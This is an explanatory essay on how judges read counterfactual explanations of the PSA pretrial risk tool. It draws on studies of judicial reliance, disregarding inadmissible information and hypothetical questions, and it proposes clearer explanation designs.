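In the second version, McGrath has no excuse, but his lawyer says staff have confused him with another man who went to jail. The judge can't settle this in a five-minute hearing. If the lawyer is right, the recommendation should be C, which means about one meeting a month instead of two. The judge might choose C for now and ask staff to check. A possible pending charge in another state would deserve more checking, since it would change the recommendation from D to F.

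Such doubts are realistic. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of bail decisions in Texas, notes that errors in criminal justice data are pervasive. Records from other states are a particular problem. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utah's software could not produce a PSA for people whose out-of-state records it could not read.

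The two versions weaken different parts of the judges' argument. In the snowstorm case, the imagined record is false, but the judge has decided it describes McGrath more fairly than the real one. P6's question, why something that didn't happen should matter, assumes that the imagined record is false, but in the mistaken-identity case the judge doesn't yet know whether it is.

If the judge has no such doubts and thinks the PSA weighs the facts sensibly, the explanation gives little reason to change anything. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges might rely less on a model that is more sensitive to its inputs. Sensitivity is a problem when the judge doubts the fact on which the recommendation depends, or the weight the tool gives it. But if people who miss two hearings really are much more likely to miss another than people who miss one, a good tool should treat them differently.

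### When there is nothing to adjust

The reply to the judges works only if they rely on the recommendation, and a simple formula shows how much. Number the letters A to F from 1 to 6. Let o be the judge's own view, r the recommendation, and w the weight that the judge gives the recommendation, from 0 (none) to 1 (total):

decision = o + w × (r − o)

In the snowstorm case, suppose the judge disregards the excused hearing and independently arrives at B, or 2. The recommendation is D, or 4. If the judge gives the recommendation a weight of one half, the decision is 3, or C. Using the explanation to correct the recommendation to B lowers the decision to 2, or B, which removes the one-letter increase caused by a hearing the judge had meant to excuse.

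With a weight of 0.1, the same correction moves the decision from 2.2 to 2. Both are closest to B, so the outcome stays the same. With a weight of 0, there is nothing to adjust, and the judges' argument holds completely. Real judges don't calculate like this, and the letters are not evenly spaced steps, but the same logic applies to less precise reasoning.

An explanation might instead make a judge trust the tool less, which would lower w. If the judge already agreed with the recommendation, r − o is zero, and changing w doesn't change the decision. Some of the study's judges could therefore have learned something about the PSA without any reason to change their decisions.

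### P4's two exceptions

P4 described two situations in which an explanation might matter. The first was the jump of several letters that would have made P4 doubt the PSA. In that case, P4 said, "I would probably change my original condition". A large jump is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not show that anything is wrong, because the changed fact might be very important or the defendant might be near a boundary on both scores at once.

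The second exception was for factors that someone explains away in court. P4 generally would not use the explanations to disregard factors, but gave the example of a defendant who missed hearings more than two years ago and has since been through treatment. If P4 was persuaded that the defendant had changed, "then that adjustment could be made". P4 also thought an explanation could show which facts to ask about at a hearing.

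This is the same reasoning as in the snowstorm case, and the closest any of the judges came to accepting the reply. It would not help McGrath with his older missed hearing, but it could help Cody Decker, another of the study's invented defendants, who was charged with trespassing. Removing Decker's older missed hearing would lead to a milder recommendation.

P4 expected to use explanations this way only in court, with lawyers present, and not for decisions made on paper. That would exclude the first release decision in some courts, including those in the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied. Judges there decide from a file containing the charges, the police officer's sworn statement and sometimes a PSA report, and they can also search for the defendant's criminal history online. The defendant and the lawyers have no chance to speak, so they can't tell the judge about something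 like the snowstorm.

### What the eight judges said about the PSA

The judges' comments suggest that they gave the PSA some weight, but not much. P1 "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and was more interested in the details behind them. P2 relied mostly on the charge and the nine facts. P5 said that people accused of sexual offenses would probably be held on a high bond whatever the PSA recommended. P7 claimed never to look at the recommendations in court and called the tool "totally not valid for domestic violence cases".

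Some of the same judges also described deferring to the risk assessment. P2 accepted the result when scores were very low or very high, but went back to the individual facts when scores were 3, 4 or 5. P4 called the nine facts the most important part of the report, but would "tend to default" to the recommendation for consistency when it was close to P4's own view.

McGrath has scores of 5 and 4, so P2 would look at his facts more closely. An explanation should be most useful here, because it shows which of those facts the recommendation depends on. For a defendant with two scores of 1, P2 would simply accept the result.

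P3 gave the PSA the most weight, apparently because of a misunderstanding. P3 described it as a kind of pilot program and said, "I've been asked to defer to the PSA", even when its conditions seemed a lot to ask of someone. One of the researchers had attended the training, where, according to Yacoby and colleagues, the trainers told judges that they kept full discretion but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. P3 took this as a stronger instruction than the trainers gave.

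P3 relied on the recommendation and so had more reason than most to want to know how it worked. Yet P3 also answered "No change" after the researchers corrected the misreading. Perhaps a judge who feels obliged to follow a recommendation has as little use for doubts about it as a judge who ignores it. P3's weight in the formula was high, but P3 may not have felt free to lower it or to replace the D with a B.

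The judges' behavior also differed from some of their descriptions of it. Yacoby and colleagues observed that judges usually began with the class of charge and the violence flag, then scanned the nine facts for anything unusual. If they found nothing, they went on to the recommendation. P1, P2 and P4 described a larger role for the nine facts than this.

### Interviews with other judges

Judges elsewhere have given similarly mixed accounts. DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. All the judges found some value in it, and they tended to call it "one tool among many". Even its strongest supporters mostly saw it as confirming decisions they had already reached, and thought it would be more useful to less experienced colleagues.

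These judges would override the PSA because of facts it leaves out, such as mental illness, a weapon or a frightened victim. One judge objected that people charged with public nuisance offenses often missed hearings, scored as very high risk and received no recommendation for release. She thought this was counterproductive. McGrath, who was charged with public intoxication and had missed several hearings, is a milder example of the same problem. A judge who shared her view could learn from his list that he got a D rather than a B because of the missed hearings.

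For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large counties that used various risk tools. The judges relied on scores selectively, often when they were short of time or needed to justify an unpopular decision. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted sometimes using a score to justify releasing someone a victim wanted locked up.

Judge Brown, another participant, wanted to know why a defendant had received a high score before deciding whether to agree with it. Counterfactual explanations are meant to help with this. But he also found scores most useful when he had no time to read the rest of the file, and at those times he would also have the least time to read an explanation of the score.

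Surveys suggest heavier use. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. But a judge can make the recommended decision without being influenced by the recommendation, so researchers can't measure influence without knowing what judges would have decided on their own.

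*Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* used invented cases. Giving participants structured guidelines did not change how likely they were to choose release on recognizance or bail, but the presence of a defense lawyer did, as did whether the court had a traditional bail system. The participants, few of them judges, rated what they would probably do rather than deciding real cases.

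### What happens when judges see the recommendation

The best evidence comes from the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and a similar one in Utah that covered 9,855 cases. The percentages for Dane County come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, and those for Utah follow from figures that Imai and colleagues report:

| Share of all cases | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
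|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Cash bail, although the tool recommended release without it | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| No cash bail, although the tool recommended something stricter | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Dane County the tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, while in Utah the judges were much harsher than the tool. Yet in both places, seeing the report raised agreement between judges and the tool by about 6 percentage points. *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, likewise describes the effect in Dane County as modest.

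In Dane County, decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen it. So when judges say in a survey that their decisions are usually consistent with a tool, most of that consistency may have nothing to do with the tool. Seeing the report increased matching decisions by about one case in 18. The standard error was 2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 2 to 10 points.

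This makes the result of the think-aloud study less surprising. If the whole PSA report changes about one decision in 18, it would change about two of the study's roughly 35 decisions. An explanation of the recommendation would probably change fewer, since it mainly affects judges who rely on the recommendation. The trials may overstate that reliance, because the report also gives judges a convenient summary of the defendant's record.

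These figures are averages, and they don't show whether all judges rely on the PSA a little or a few rely on it heavily. They also measure net movement toward the recommendation. If the report pushed some judges away from it, more decisions changed than the net figures show.

### Evidence from Kentucky and Virginia

Field studies also find large differences between judges. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that used risk assessments to reduce incarceration of low-risk people. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but incarceration rates barely changed, and some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

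Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a much stronger effect in marginal Kentucky cases, where a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score.

Kentucky used a different tool from the PSA at the time. It scored defendants from 0 to 24 and rated them low risk up to 5 points, moderate risk from 6 to 13, and high risk from 14 up, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The two findings from Kentucky are compatible because a recommendation can strongly affect marginal cases without changing the total number of people in jail much.

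Marginal cases are also where counterfactual explanations should matter, because changing a single fact could alter the recommendation. If judges rely on recommendations most in these cases, the reply to P6 is stronger there than the averages from Dane County and Utah suggest.

But the reason for the effect may limit what an explanation can do. Albright thinks recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the tool, as Judge Hall did with victims. A judge who wants this protection needs a lenient recommendation, and how close it came to being strict makes little difference.

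Judges also depart from tools when they disagree about what a fact means. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* summarizes Stevenson and Doleac's work on sentencing in Virginia, where the risk tool counted youth as a risk factor but courts had traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, judges sentenced young people more harshly, but the increase was much smaller than it would have been if they had always followed the tool.

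An explanation could help a judge make this kind of compromise deliberately. In the study, the defendant with the marijuana charge would have received a C instead of a D if he had been 23, so a judge who thinks youth should not count against him can see how much it did.

### Judges' accounts and predictable decisions

Judges may misreport how much they rely on a tool. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them, and note that judges may play down the PSA's influence to protect their professional standing. This matters for the relevance argument because a judge can reasonably ignore the explanation of a recommendation they give no weight. If they are mistaken about giving it no weight, they may be letting an excused hearing affect the decision without noticing, and they have little reason to check.

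Manchanda and colleagues tested whether judges treat each case as individually as they tend to say they do. They used records of 22,361 bail decisions made from 2020 to 2025 by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender before deciding whether to release the person on a personal bond or require a secured one.

The researchers built small decision trees for each magistrate, which predict a decision from the answers to a series of at most five questions, such as whether the person has a pending case. The trees correctly predicted between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

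These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers first excluded the decisions that none of their good models could predict, which were 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always guessing "refused" would be right that often. Even when a tree predicts a decision correctly, it may not show how the magistrate reached it.

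The results are still evidence against the idea that most decisions depend on details unique to the defendant. They also show that magistrates may not share one another's rules. When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time but with one another only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates disagreed with each other in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

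Predictable decisions can be lawful. Bail law requires judges to consider the charge, the person's criminal history and their record of coming to court, and a judge who weighs these the same way each time is still assessing the individual. But such a judge's decisions would change if particular facts changed, much as the PSA's scores would, so one could write counterfactual explanations for those decisions too.

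Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and arrest documents for a sample of the decisions that the trees could not predict. Every case involved a mistake in the data or forms, charges from outside the county, or circumstances that the magistrate mentioned but the database did not contain. McGrath's disputed jail sentence and his snowstorm fit the same categories. In cases like these, the judge has a reason to depart from the usual rule, and a judge who relies on the PSA needs to know how much its recommendation depends on the fact in question.

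## What a misread explanation could do to a defendant

A judge who mistakes a counterfactual explanation for fact could send Jay McGrath to jail. If the judge understands the explanation and ignores it, McGrath is no worse off than he would have been without it.

### From an imagined charge to a money bond

Suppose a court adds the study's explanations to its PSA reports. A judge reads that McGrath's recommendation rises from D to F with a pending charge, and concludes that McGrath has another open case. The judge now believes the report recommends no release or, if McGrath is released anyway, a money bond and maximum conditions. The judge sets a bond. If McGrath can't pay it, he waits in jail because the judge mistook a hypothetical charge for a real one.

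It would not help McGrath if the judge gave the PSA little weight. A judge who ignores the letter would still treat a second open case as a reason for caution, so the mistake affects the judge's own view as well as the recommendation. Suppose the judge would have chosen C for McGrath but would choose E for a man with another case pending. If the judge gives the tool no weight, the decision moves from C to E. If the judge gives it a weight of one half, the decision still moves up two letters, because the judge's view and the recommendation have both risen by two. A misread explanation can therefore affect even judges who don't rely on the tool, though an explanation they understood would matter little to them.

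Yacoby and colleagues give the example of a judge who detains someone because of an imagined prior conviction, and conclude that this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process. They don't cite a court case in which this happened, and none appears to have become known by December 2026. The danger is an inference from a laboratory study with invented defendants. It also depends on courts adopting such explanations, which the guidance for the PSA does not require.

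### What McGrath would need in order to object

Due process is the constitutional requirement that the government follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) cites *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court case about welfare benefits, for one part of it, the rule that a decision must rest on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing. Bail hearings are less formal than trials, and judges there often rely on information that a trial would exclude. But McGrath's imagined charge is not evidence at all, because no one claims that it exists.

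McGrath could make this argument only if someone noticed the mistake. If the judge says, "With your other case pending, I'm setting a bond," McGrath can reply that he has no other case and point to the PSA report, which has "No" beside pending charge. But if the judge only announces an amount, nothing the judge says would reveal the mistake. A bond against the tool's advice wouldn't look suspicious either in courts like those in the Utah trial, where judges were often harsher than the tool recommended.

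McGrath would need to hear the judge's reasons to contest a bond set without explanation. His lawyer would need a copy of the report, including the list of imagined changes, and would need to know that judges sometimes misread such lists. In the Utah counties where judges make the first decision on paper, he would have none of this help at that stage.

An appeal might not help much. Courts generally presume that judges disregard information they should not use, as the Supreme Court did in *Harris v. Rivera* (1981). In 1990, when federal district courts held about 20,000 trials a year, appeals courts reversed only thirty verdicts because of errors about evidence, according to a count cited by Wistrich and colleagues. Those figures concern trials, not bail, but a person charged with public intoxication might well see his case end before an appeal was decided.

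The defendant's best chance is for someone to correct the judge immediately. That would be enough only if the judge could then disregard the imagined charge completely when deciding.

### Whether judges can disregard what they have seen

The judges in the think-aloud study said they would return to their first decisions after a correction, but the researchers did not measure whether the misreading had any lasting influence. The design also made returning easy, because each judge had chosen an option before seeing the explanation and could repeat it. A judge in court who received the explanation together with the report would have no earlier decision to return to.

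Wistrich and colleagues tested a related ability in 265 sitting judges at five judicial education conferences. The judges read short invented cases and decided them. In each case, some judges saw a piece of information that the law told them to disregard, while others read the same case without it. Where judges had to rule on the information themselves, the last column counts only those who excluded it, apart from the search, where the ruling was itself the decision:

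| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 in failed settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A demand for $10 million in failed settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted the defendant | 49.1% | 20.0% |
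| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant revealed after prosecutors promised not to use them against him | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a search | Found enough grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession obtained after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted the defendant | 17.7% | 20.7% |

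The judges failed to disregard five of the seven kinds of information, although the result for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. In the case with the private admission, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him credit as a producer. On a tape, he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for it. Most judges who ruled that the tape was confidential still ruled against him.

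Leaving out the judges who admitted the information could have distorted these comparisons, since those who excluded it may have differed from the rest. But it doesn't explain the two largest differences in verdicts, which become slightly wider when every judge who saw the information is counted. Of those judges, 27.8% ruled for the consultant and 16.7% convicted the defendant in the rape case.

The judges did much better with the search and the confession. The confession was strong evidence because the suspect knew where the robber had thrown away his mask and gun, and the police had not told him. Yet judges who had read and excluded it convicted at almost the same rate as judges who had never seen it. A small influence could still have gone undetected. In the search case, the experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

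Wistrich and colleagues aren't sure why these two cases differed. They suggest that judges may have simple rules of thumb for searches, such as not accepting an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. They also note that judges did worse where a higher court was unlikely to overturn the decision. If that is the reason, it is bad news for McGrath, because judges have a lot of discretion over release and higher courts often defer to them.

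### Why a false charge might be easier to disregard

The judges in these experiments had to ignore information that was relevant and often true. It should be easier for a judge to ignore a charge after learning that it doesn't exist. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from earlier research, mostly on mock jurors, that people are most likely to succeed in ignoring information when something has destroyed its credibility. In one experiment they cite, mock jurors used evidence that a judge had excluded on due-process grounds, but not the same evidence when the judge had excluded it as unreliable.

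The reason given for disregarding information seems to matter too. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a meta-analysis which found that evidence jurors were told to disregard still had a small but robust effect on their verdicts. When the evidence favored the prosecution, the instructions were less successful if they gave no reason or explained that the police had obtained it illegally. McGrath's judge would have a strong reason to disregard the charge, because it never existed.

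Some judges in the 2005 experiments may also have used the information on purpose because they thought it led to a fairer result. Wistrich and colleagues think this is unlikely, since it would not explain why a settlement demand could either raise or lower damages. But if some judges did, their behavior is little evidence of how they would treat McGrath, because no judge would think it fair to punish him for an imaginary charge.

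Knowing something is false doesn't always remove its influence, though. People tend to base estimates on whatever number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Wistrich and colleagues mention an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after considering whether it was above 558°F, a figure nobody could have believed. The F on McGrath's screen might likewise make a strict option seem more natural, but the screen also shows a B, which might have the opposite effect.

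Disregarding information is also harder when people have other demands on their attention, and a judge who has just been corrected in a five-minute hearing still has to think about the charge, the record and the lawyers' arguments. Some people overcorrect. In several studies, mock jurors who had to ignore damaging evidence treated the person it damaged more favorably than jurors who had never seen it did. A corrected judge could therefore give McGrath milder conditions than he would otherwise have received.

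### Hypothetical questions and later judgments

Experiments on hypothetical questions are closer to McGrath's situation because they present the information as imagined from the start. Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001), in *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, found that such questions could substantially bias what people did next. In one of their experiments, according to Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011), fewer participants voted for a candidate after hypothetical questions like those used in "push polls", which spread damaging ideas about a politician while appearing to ask for an opinion.

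The bias grew when people thought harder about the question, mainly when the imagined information was relevant to their decision. In interviews afterwards, participants seemed unaware of the influence. If the same is true of judges, a judge could sincerely say they had set the imagined charge aside and still be influenced by it.

*Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Moore, Neal and colleagues, 2012) followed this up with six studies, some of them about legal decisions. In one, prospective jurors answered questions like those lawyers ask during jury selection. Some were asked whether they could be impartial if, hypothetically, the defendant belonged to a gang. These jurors were more likely to find him guilty in a simulated case, and they recommended harsher sentences. Fitzsimons and Shiv also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

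Accounts of the research differ on whether a warning helps. Stanford GSB reports that jurors were influenced even though the questionnaire told them not to draw conclusions from the questions. Medical News Today describes a separate group who were warned and seemed able to correct for the question, as they were less likely to convict. The University of Alberta's press release, *Hypothetically tweaking* (2011), matches the second account. Moore says there that jurors who weren't warned seemed to treat the gang membership as fact, a mistake very similar to the judges'.

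The jurors' mistake was more understandable because they didn't know whether the defendant was in a gang and could reasonably wonder why a lawyer would ask. McGrath's judge has a report stating that he has no pending charge, and in the study the researchers corrected each misreading. On this evidence, a correction should remove at least some of the influence.

Other features of the judge's situation could strengthen the influence. A judge who wonders what the other charge was, as P8 did, is thinking hard about relevant information before being corrected. Medical News Today also reports that hypothetical questions have more influence when they fit what people already believe, and less as time passes. A judge can easily believe that a man who has been to jail and missed several hearings has another open case, and deciding within minutes at a short hearing leaves little time for the influence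 to fade.

To measure what effect a misreading still has after it is corrected, researchers could give some judges only the PSA report and others the report with an explanation. They would correct any misreading before asking for a first decision. Asking judges how confident they felt would also help. In an early version of Wistrich and colleagues' rape case, few judges convicted whether or not they had seen the sexual history, but those who had seen it were more confident in their acquittals. Yacoby and colleagues' survey instructions told judges to expect a question about confidence, but the paper reports no confidence ratings.

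### Mistakes in the defendant's favor

A judge could also wrongly believe that McGrath had missed only one recent hearing and choose B instead of D. McGrath would then have one phone contact a month instead of a meeting every two weeks. P8 made this kind of mistake about another defendant. The mistake could persist after a correction, since the judges in the rape case failed to disregard information that helped the defendant.

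For McGrath, this mistake would be much less serious than an undeserved bond. The court would lose some supervision of a man who might miss another hearing, but most people with his scores come to court. The mistake might be harder to catch, because his lawyer would have little reason to point it out and the prosecutor might not notice. The two kinds of mistake would not cancel out across many cases, because one defendant's easier release does not help another who is in jail.

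The harm would also fall unevenly. An explanation lists only changes that alter the recommendation, so for a defendant with an A, the mildest option, every listed change leads to something stricter, as on the list P5 saw. A judge who takes those changes as real can only hurt a defendant with an A, while the same mistake can only help one with an F. Several judges in the study stopped to ask which version was real because they saw changes in both directions, which a list for an A or an F can never contain.

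## Designing explanations that judges can read and use

Clearer wording might stop a judge from jailing McGrath over an imagined charge, but it would not give the judge a reason to use the explanation. More judges might simply ask, as P6 did, why something that didn't happen should matter. Making the explanation useful probably takes different content.

### Rewriting one line of McGrath's screen

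In the original line, the D "decreases" to a B if McGrath's entry for recent missed hearings "changes". A safer version might be:

> McGrath's record shows two or more missed hearings in the past two years. Nothing in his record has changed. The PSA and release matrix recommend D for this record. They would have recommended B if he had missed only one hearing in that time.

This version puts the real entry next to the imagined one, so the judge doesn't have to look back up the screen. It says that the tool is what would have behaved differently, and "would have" shows that the single missed hearing is imaginary. It is also much longer, but the repetition may be worth the space. Stating once, at the top, that nothing has changed would be shorter, but the judges in the study misread the options despite a similar paragraph above the boxes.

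The two red boxes also need work, because they made judges ask which one was real. A single list would be better, with a note that each line imagines one change and that none of these changes has happened. The list should still show changes in both directions, because the contradictions at least made some judges stop and ask.

Before it accepts a decision, software could also prompt the judge to enter how many hearings McGrath has actually missed, and show the record again if the answer is wrong. Judges would soon tire of this in court, so the question probably belongs in training and research.

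### Which of these changes researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have tested any of these changes with judges, but two studies used similar features with other people. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 online participants why a model had rejected invented loan applications. Every version showed the applicant's actual values beside the imagined ones, in a table, in sentences with "rather than", or on number lines. The format made no clear difference to how well people understood the model, but people who saw number lines took about 6 minutes to answer the questions, compared with about 8 for those who read sentences.

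*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of devices in automated homes and offices. One counterfactual was that a speaker "would be on if there was no meeting going on". The 17 participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94), but rated the content of the two kinds about equally. They also tended to prefer causal explanations when they were short of time, as judges usually are. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' personal contacts, but the result suggests that "would have" wording makes explanations less appealing.

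| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Actual entry beside the imagined one | VanNostrand and colleagues used it in every version, so they could not measure its effect |
| "Would have" wording | Trapp and colleagues tested whether people liked similar wording, not whether they misread it |
| Number lines instead of sentences | Faster answers, but no clear gain in understanding |
| The tool as the subject of the sentence | Proposal |
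| One explained list instead of two boxes | Proposal |
| A question about the actual record | Proposal |

None of these changes would stop a judge from concluding that jail made McGrath more dangerous. To prevent this, the explanation would need a separate note, like the one Tešić and Hahn tested, that the tool's points reflect correlations.

### Letting the judge ask

Yacoby and colleagues drew on P4's remarks to suggest that the software could let judges ask about a specific change instead of giving them a long list. For example, a judge who hears that a snowstorm caused one of McGrath's two recent missed hearings could enter one missed hearing instead of two and see the recommendation change to B.

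A judge who has just typed in a hypothetical change is unlikely to mistake it for new information about the case. The change would also concern something that someone in the courtroom has questioned. The judge could test combinations of changes, which the study's list left out, or learn that a change makes no difference.

The result could not replace the official score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research requires courts to answer the nine factors using only its own data and definitions, under which a hearing missed in a storm can still count. A judge could also try one change after another until the tool produced a convenient letter. This is a realistic worry because judges in Esthappan's interviews sometimes used scores to justify unpopular decisions. Courts could discourage it by keeping a log of queries and letting both lawyers see it.

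No one appears to have published a test of such a tool with judges by December 2026. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which asked 306 lay people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants could explore the prediction through a dashboard or a chatbot. They could ask for the smallest change to an applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction, or enter a changed profile and see the new result.

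Both groups relied on the AI too much, including when it was wrong. The chatbot improved understanding and trust only slightly compared with the dashboard, and a version that used a large language model to write its answers increased this over-reliance. He and colleagues suspect that exploring the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding the system. The interfaces offered five kinds of explanation together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of what-if queries, but it does show that interactive explanations don't guarantee careful use.

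### Ranges instead of single changes

An explanation can also give a range of values that would lead to a different result. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such interval explanations on 236 online participants who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's estimate. The others also saw scores for each feature's importance, a single set of changes that would lower the estimate by €50,000, or ranges of such changes.

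Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The paper's conclusion that ranges are superior is stronger than its results support. Single changes also seemed to help, though the effect could have been chance (p = 0.079), and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. When participants had to predict the AI's estimate for new houses without first seeing an explanation, no group did significantly better than another.

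In the last part of the experiment, participants chose whether to estimate a house's price themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than the control group, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Relying on the AI was often sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not tell whether people with ranges trusted it more when it was more accurate.

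VanNostrand and colleagues found a much larger advantage. People who saw ranges scored 9.24 out of 12 on questions about the loan model, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. The gap is partly due to the questions, some of which were about whether a new application would succeed. People with ranges could answer these by checking whether the application's values fell inside them, while people with single values had to guess how close the application's values needed to be, and many did.

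The PSA leaves less room for improvement because most of its inputs are already broad categories, such as "two or more" missed hearings or "23 or older". Giving ranges for its points would be more informative. McGrath's recommendation stays at D as long as he has 5 or 6 points on each scale. A judge who knew this could see that some doubts about his record wouldn't change the recommendation.

### Choosing which changes to show

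The study listed every single edit that changed the recommendation. A shorter list would be easier to read, but someone would have to choose what goes on it, and people do not always want the nearest change. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 online workers pairs of changes that would each get a rejected loan approved. The workers preferred the nearer change in about 64% of cases.

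The researchers chose pairs in which the nearer change was not the easier one, according to their own weights for how hard each fact is to change, so the 64% is not an estimate for loan explanations in general. Their weights matched the workers' choices only 36% of the time, because people disagreed about which facts were hard to change. One worker would rather have changed jobs than borrowed less. In a second study, a model that learned each person's own weights and limits predicted their choices with 84% accuracy.

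A counterfactual is useful to a judge when it changes a fact that is in doubt. The effort the change would take doesn't matter, because the judge doesn't have to carry it out. Removing McGrath's prior sentence to incarceration is a much bigger edit than changing his age slightly, but it matters a great deal if staff may have confused him with someone else, while the age edit is useless if nobody disputes his date of birth. Software can't know which facts the lawyers will dispute, which is another reason to let the judge ask about particular facts.

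### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose adding a card to each explanation that states which conclusions a reader may draw from it. Their sample card is for an applicant rejected by the German credit model and advises her to save 100 marks. It also warns her about opening a checking account and says that saving any larger amount would work too, that her housing makes no difference, and that changing jobs might alter the result.

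The card makes the provider responsible for preventing misunderstandings, since the bank, unlike the applicant, can check whether its model behaves sensibly around her case. Günther and colleagues also prove, under their definition of an informative explanation, that a counterfactual that doesn't hold across any surrounding region gives no reliable information about the model.

That problem hardly arises with the PSA, whose rules are public and simple enough to check completely. A card for McGrath would be useful mainly for its plain statements:

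> This list describes the tool and does not report any change to McGrath's record. The recommendation would still be D without his older missed hearing, or if he had a prior felony conviction. Each line changes only one fact, and changing two together may give a different result.

The card would help a judge who wanted to excuse the older missed hearing, which the study's list left out. Each court would need its own cards because courts use different release matrices, but software could produce them from a template.

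Günther and colleagues also suggest that cards could help companies meet the EU AI Act's rules on explaining high-risk systems, which apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027. They leave user testing to future work. A card also adds text that judges may skip, and it could introduce new hypotheticals for them to misread. For example, McGrath's card mentions a felony conviction that he doesn't have.

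### Showing the points

The PSA offers a simpler option, which is to show the judge how it reached the scores. McGrath's report could include this table:

| Entry in McGrath's record | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed hearings in the past 2 years | 4 | 2 |
| Older missed hearing | 1 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 0 | 2 |
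| Total | 6 | 5 |
| Totals that give the same scaled score | 5–6 | 5–6 |

Everything in the table is true of McGrath, so judges have no imagined fact to mistake for a real one. A similar table would have shown P8 that a young defendant with no record got his new-arrest score from his age. This kind of table also suits judges like P1 and P2, who cared more about the facts than the scores.

The study's judges had less of this information than some judges have in court. Yacoby and colleagues replaced the usual colored matrix with a plain list of the letters A to F, because their explanations linked the recommendation to the facts rather than to the scores. A judge with the matrix could see that McGrath's scores of 5 and 4 lead to a D, and which letters the neighboring scores would lead to.

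The table's disadvantage is that it leaves the arithmetic to the judge. To find out what excusing a hearing would do, a judge would have to subtract points on two scales, convert both totals and look up the result. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research forbids staff to calculate scores by hand because people make mistakes, and a judge in a five-minute hearing would make them too. The table would work better alongside a query tool that does the calculations. Its designers also need to choose carefully whether more points mean higher or lower risk. The same guidance recommends that reports express scores as a likelihood of success, and a judge could easily get confused if higher numbers meant more risk in one part of the report and a better chance of success in another.

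The report could also give the number and dates of the missed hearings, which might help a judge more than any counterfactual would. A judge can't tell from "two or more" whether excusing one hearing would change the recommendation. The dates would let the defendant's lawyer check whether he was in the hospital or in jail at the time.

### The case for leaving explanations out

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can make people follow advice without making them better at spotting when it is wrong, and later research has mostly supported this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

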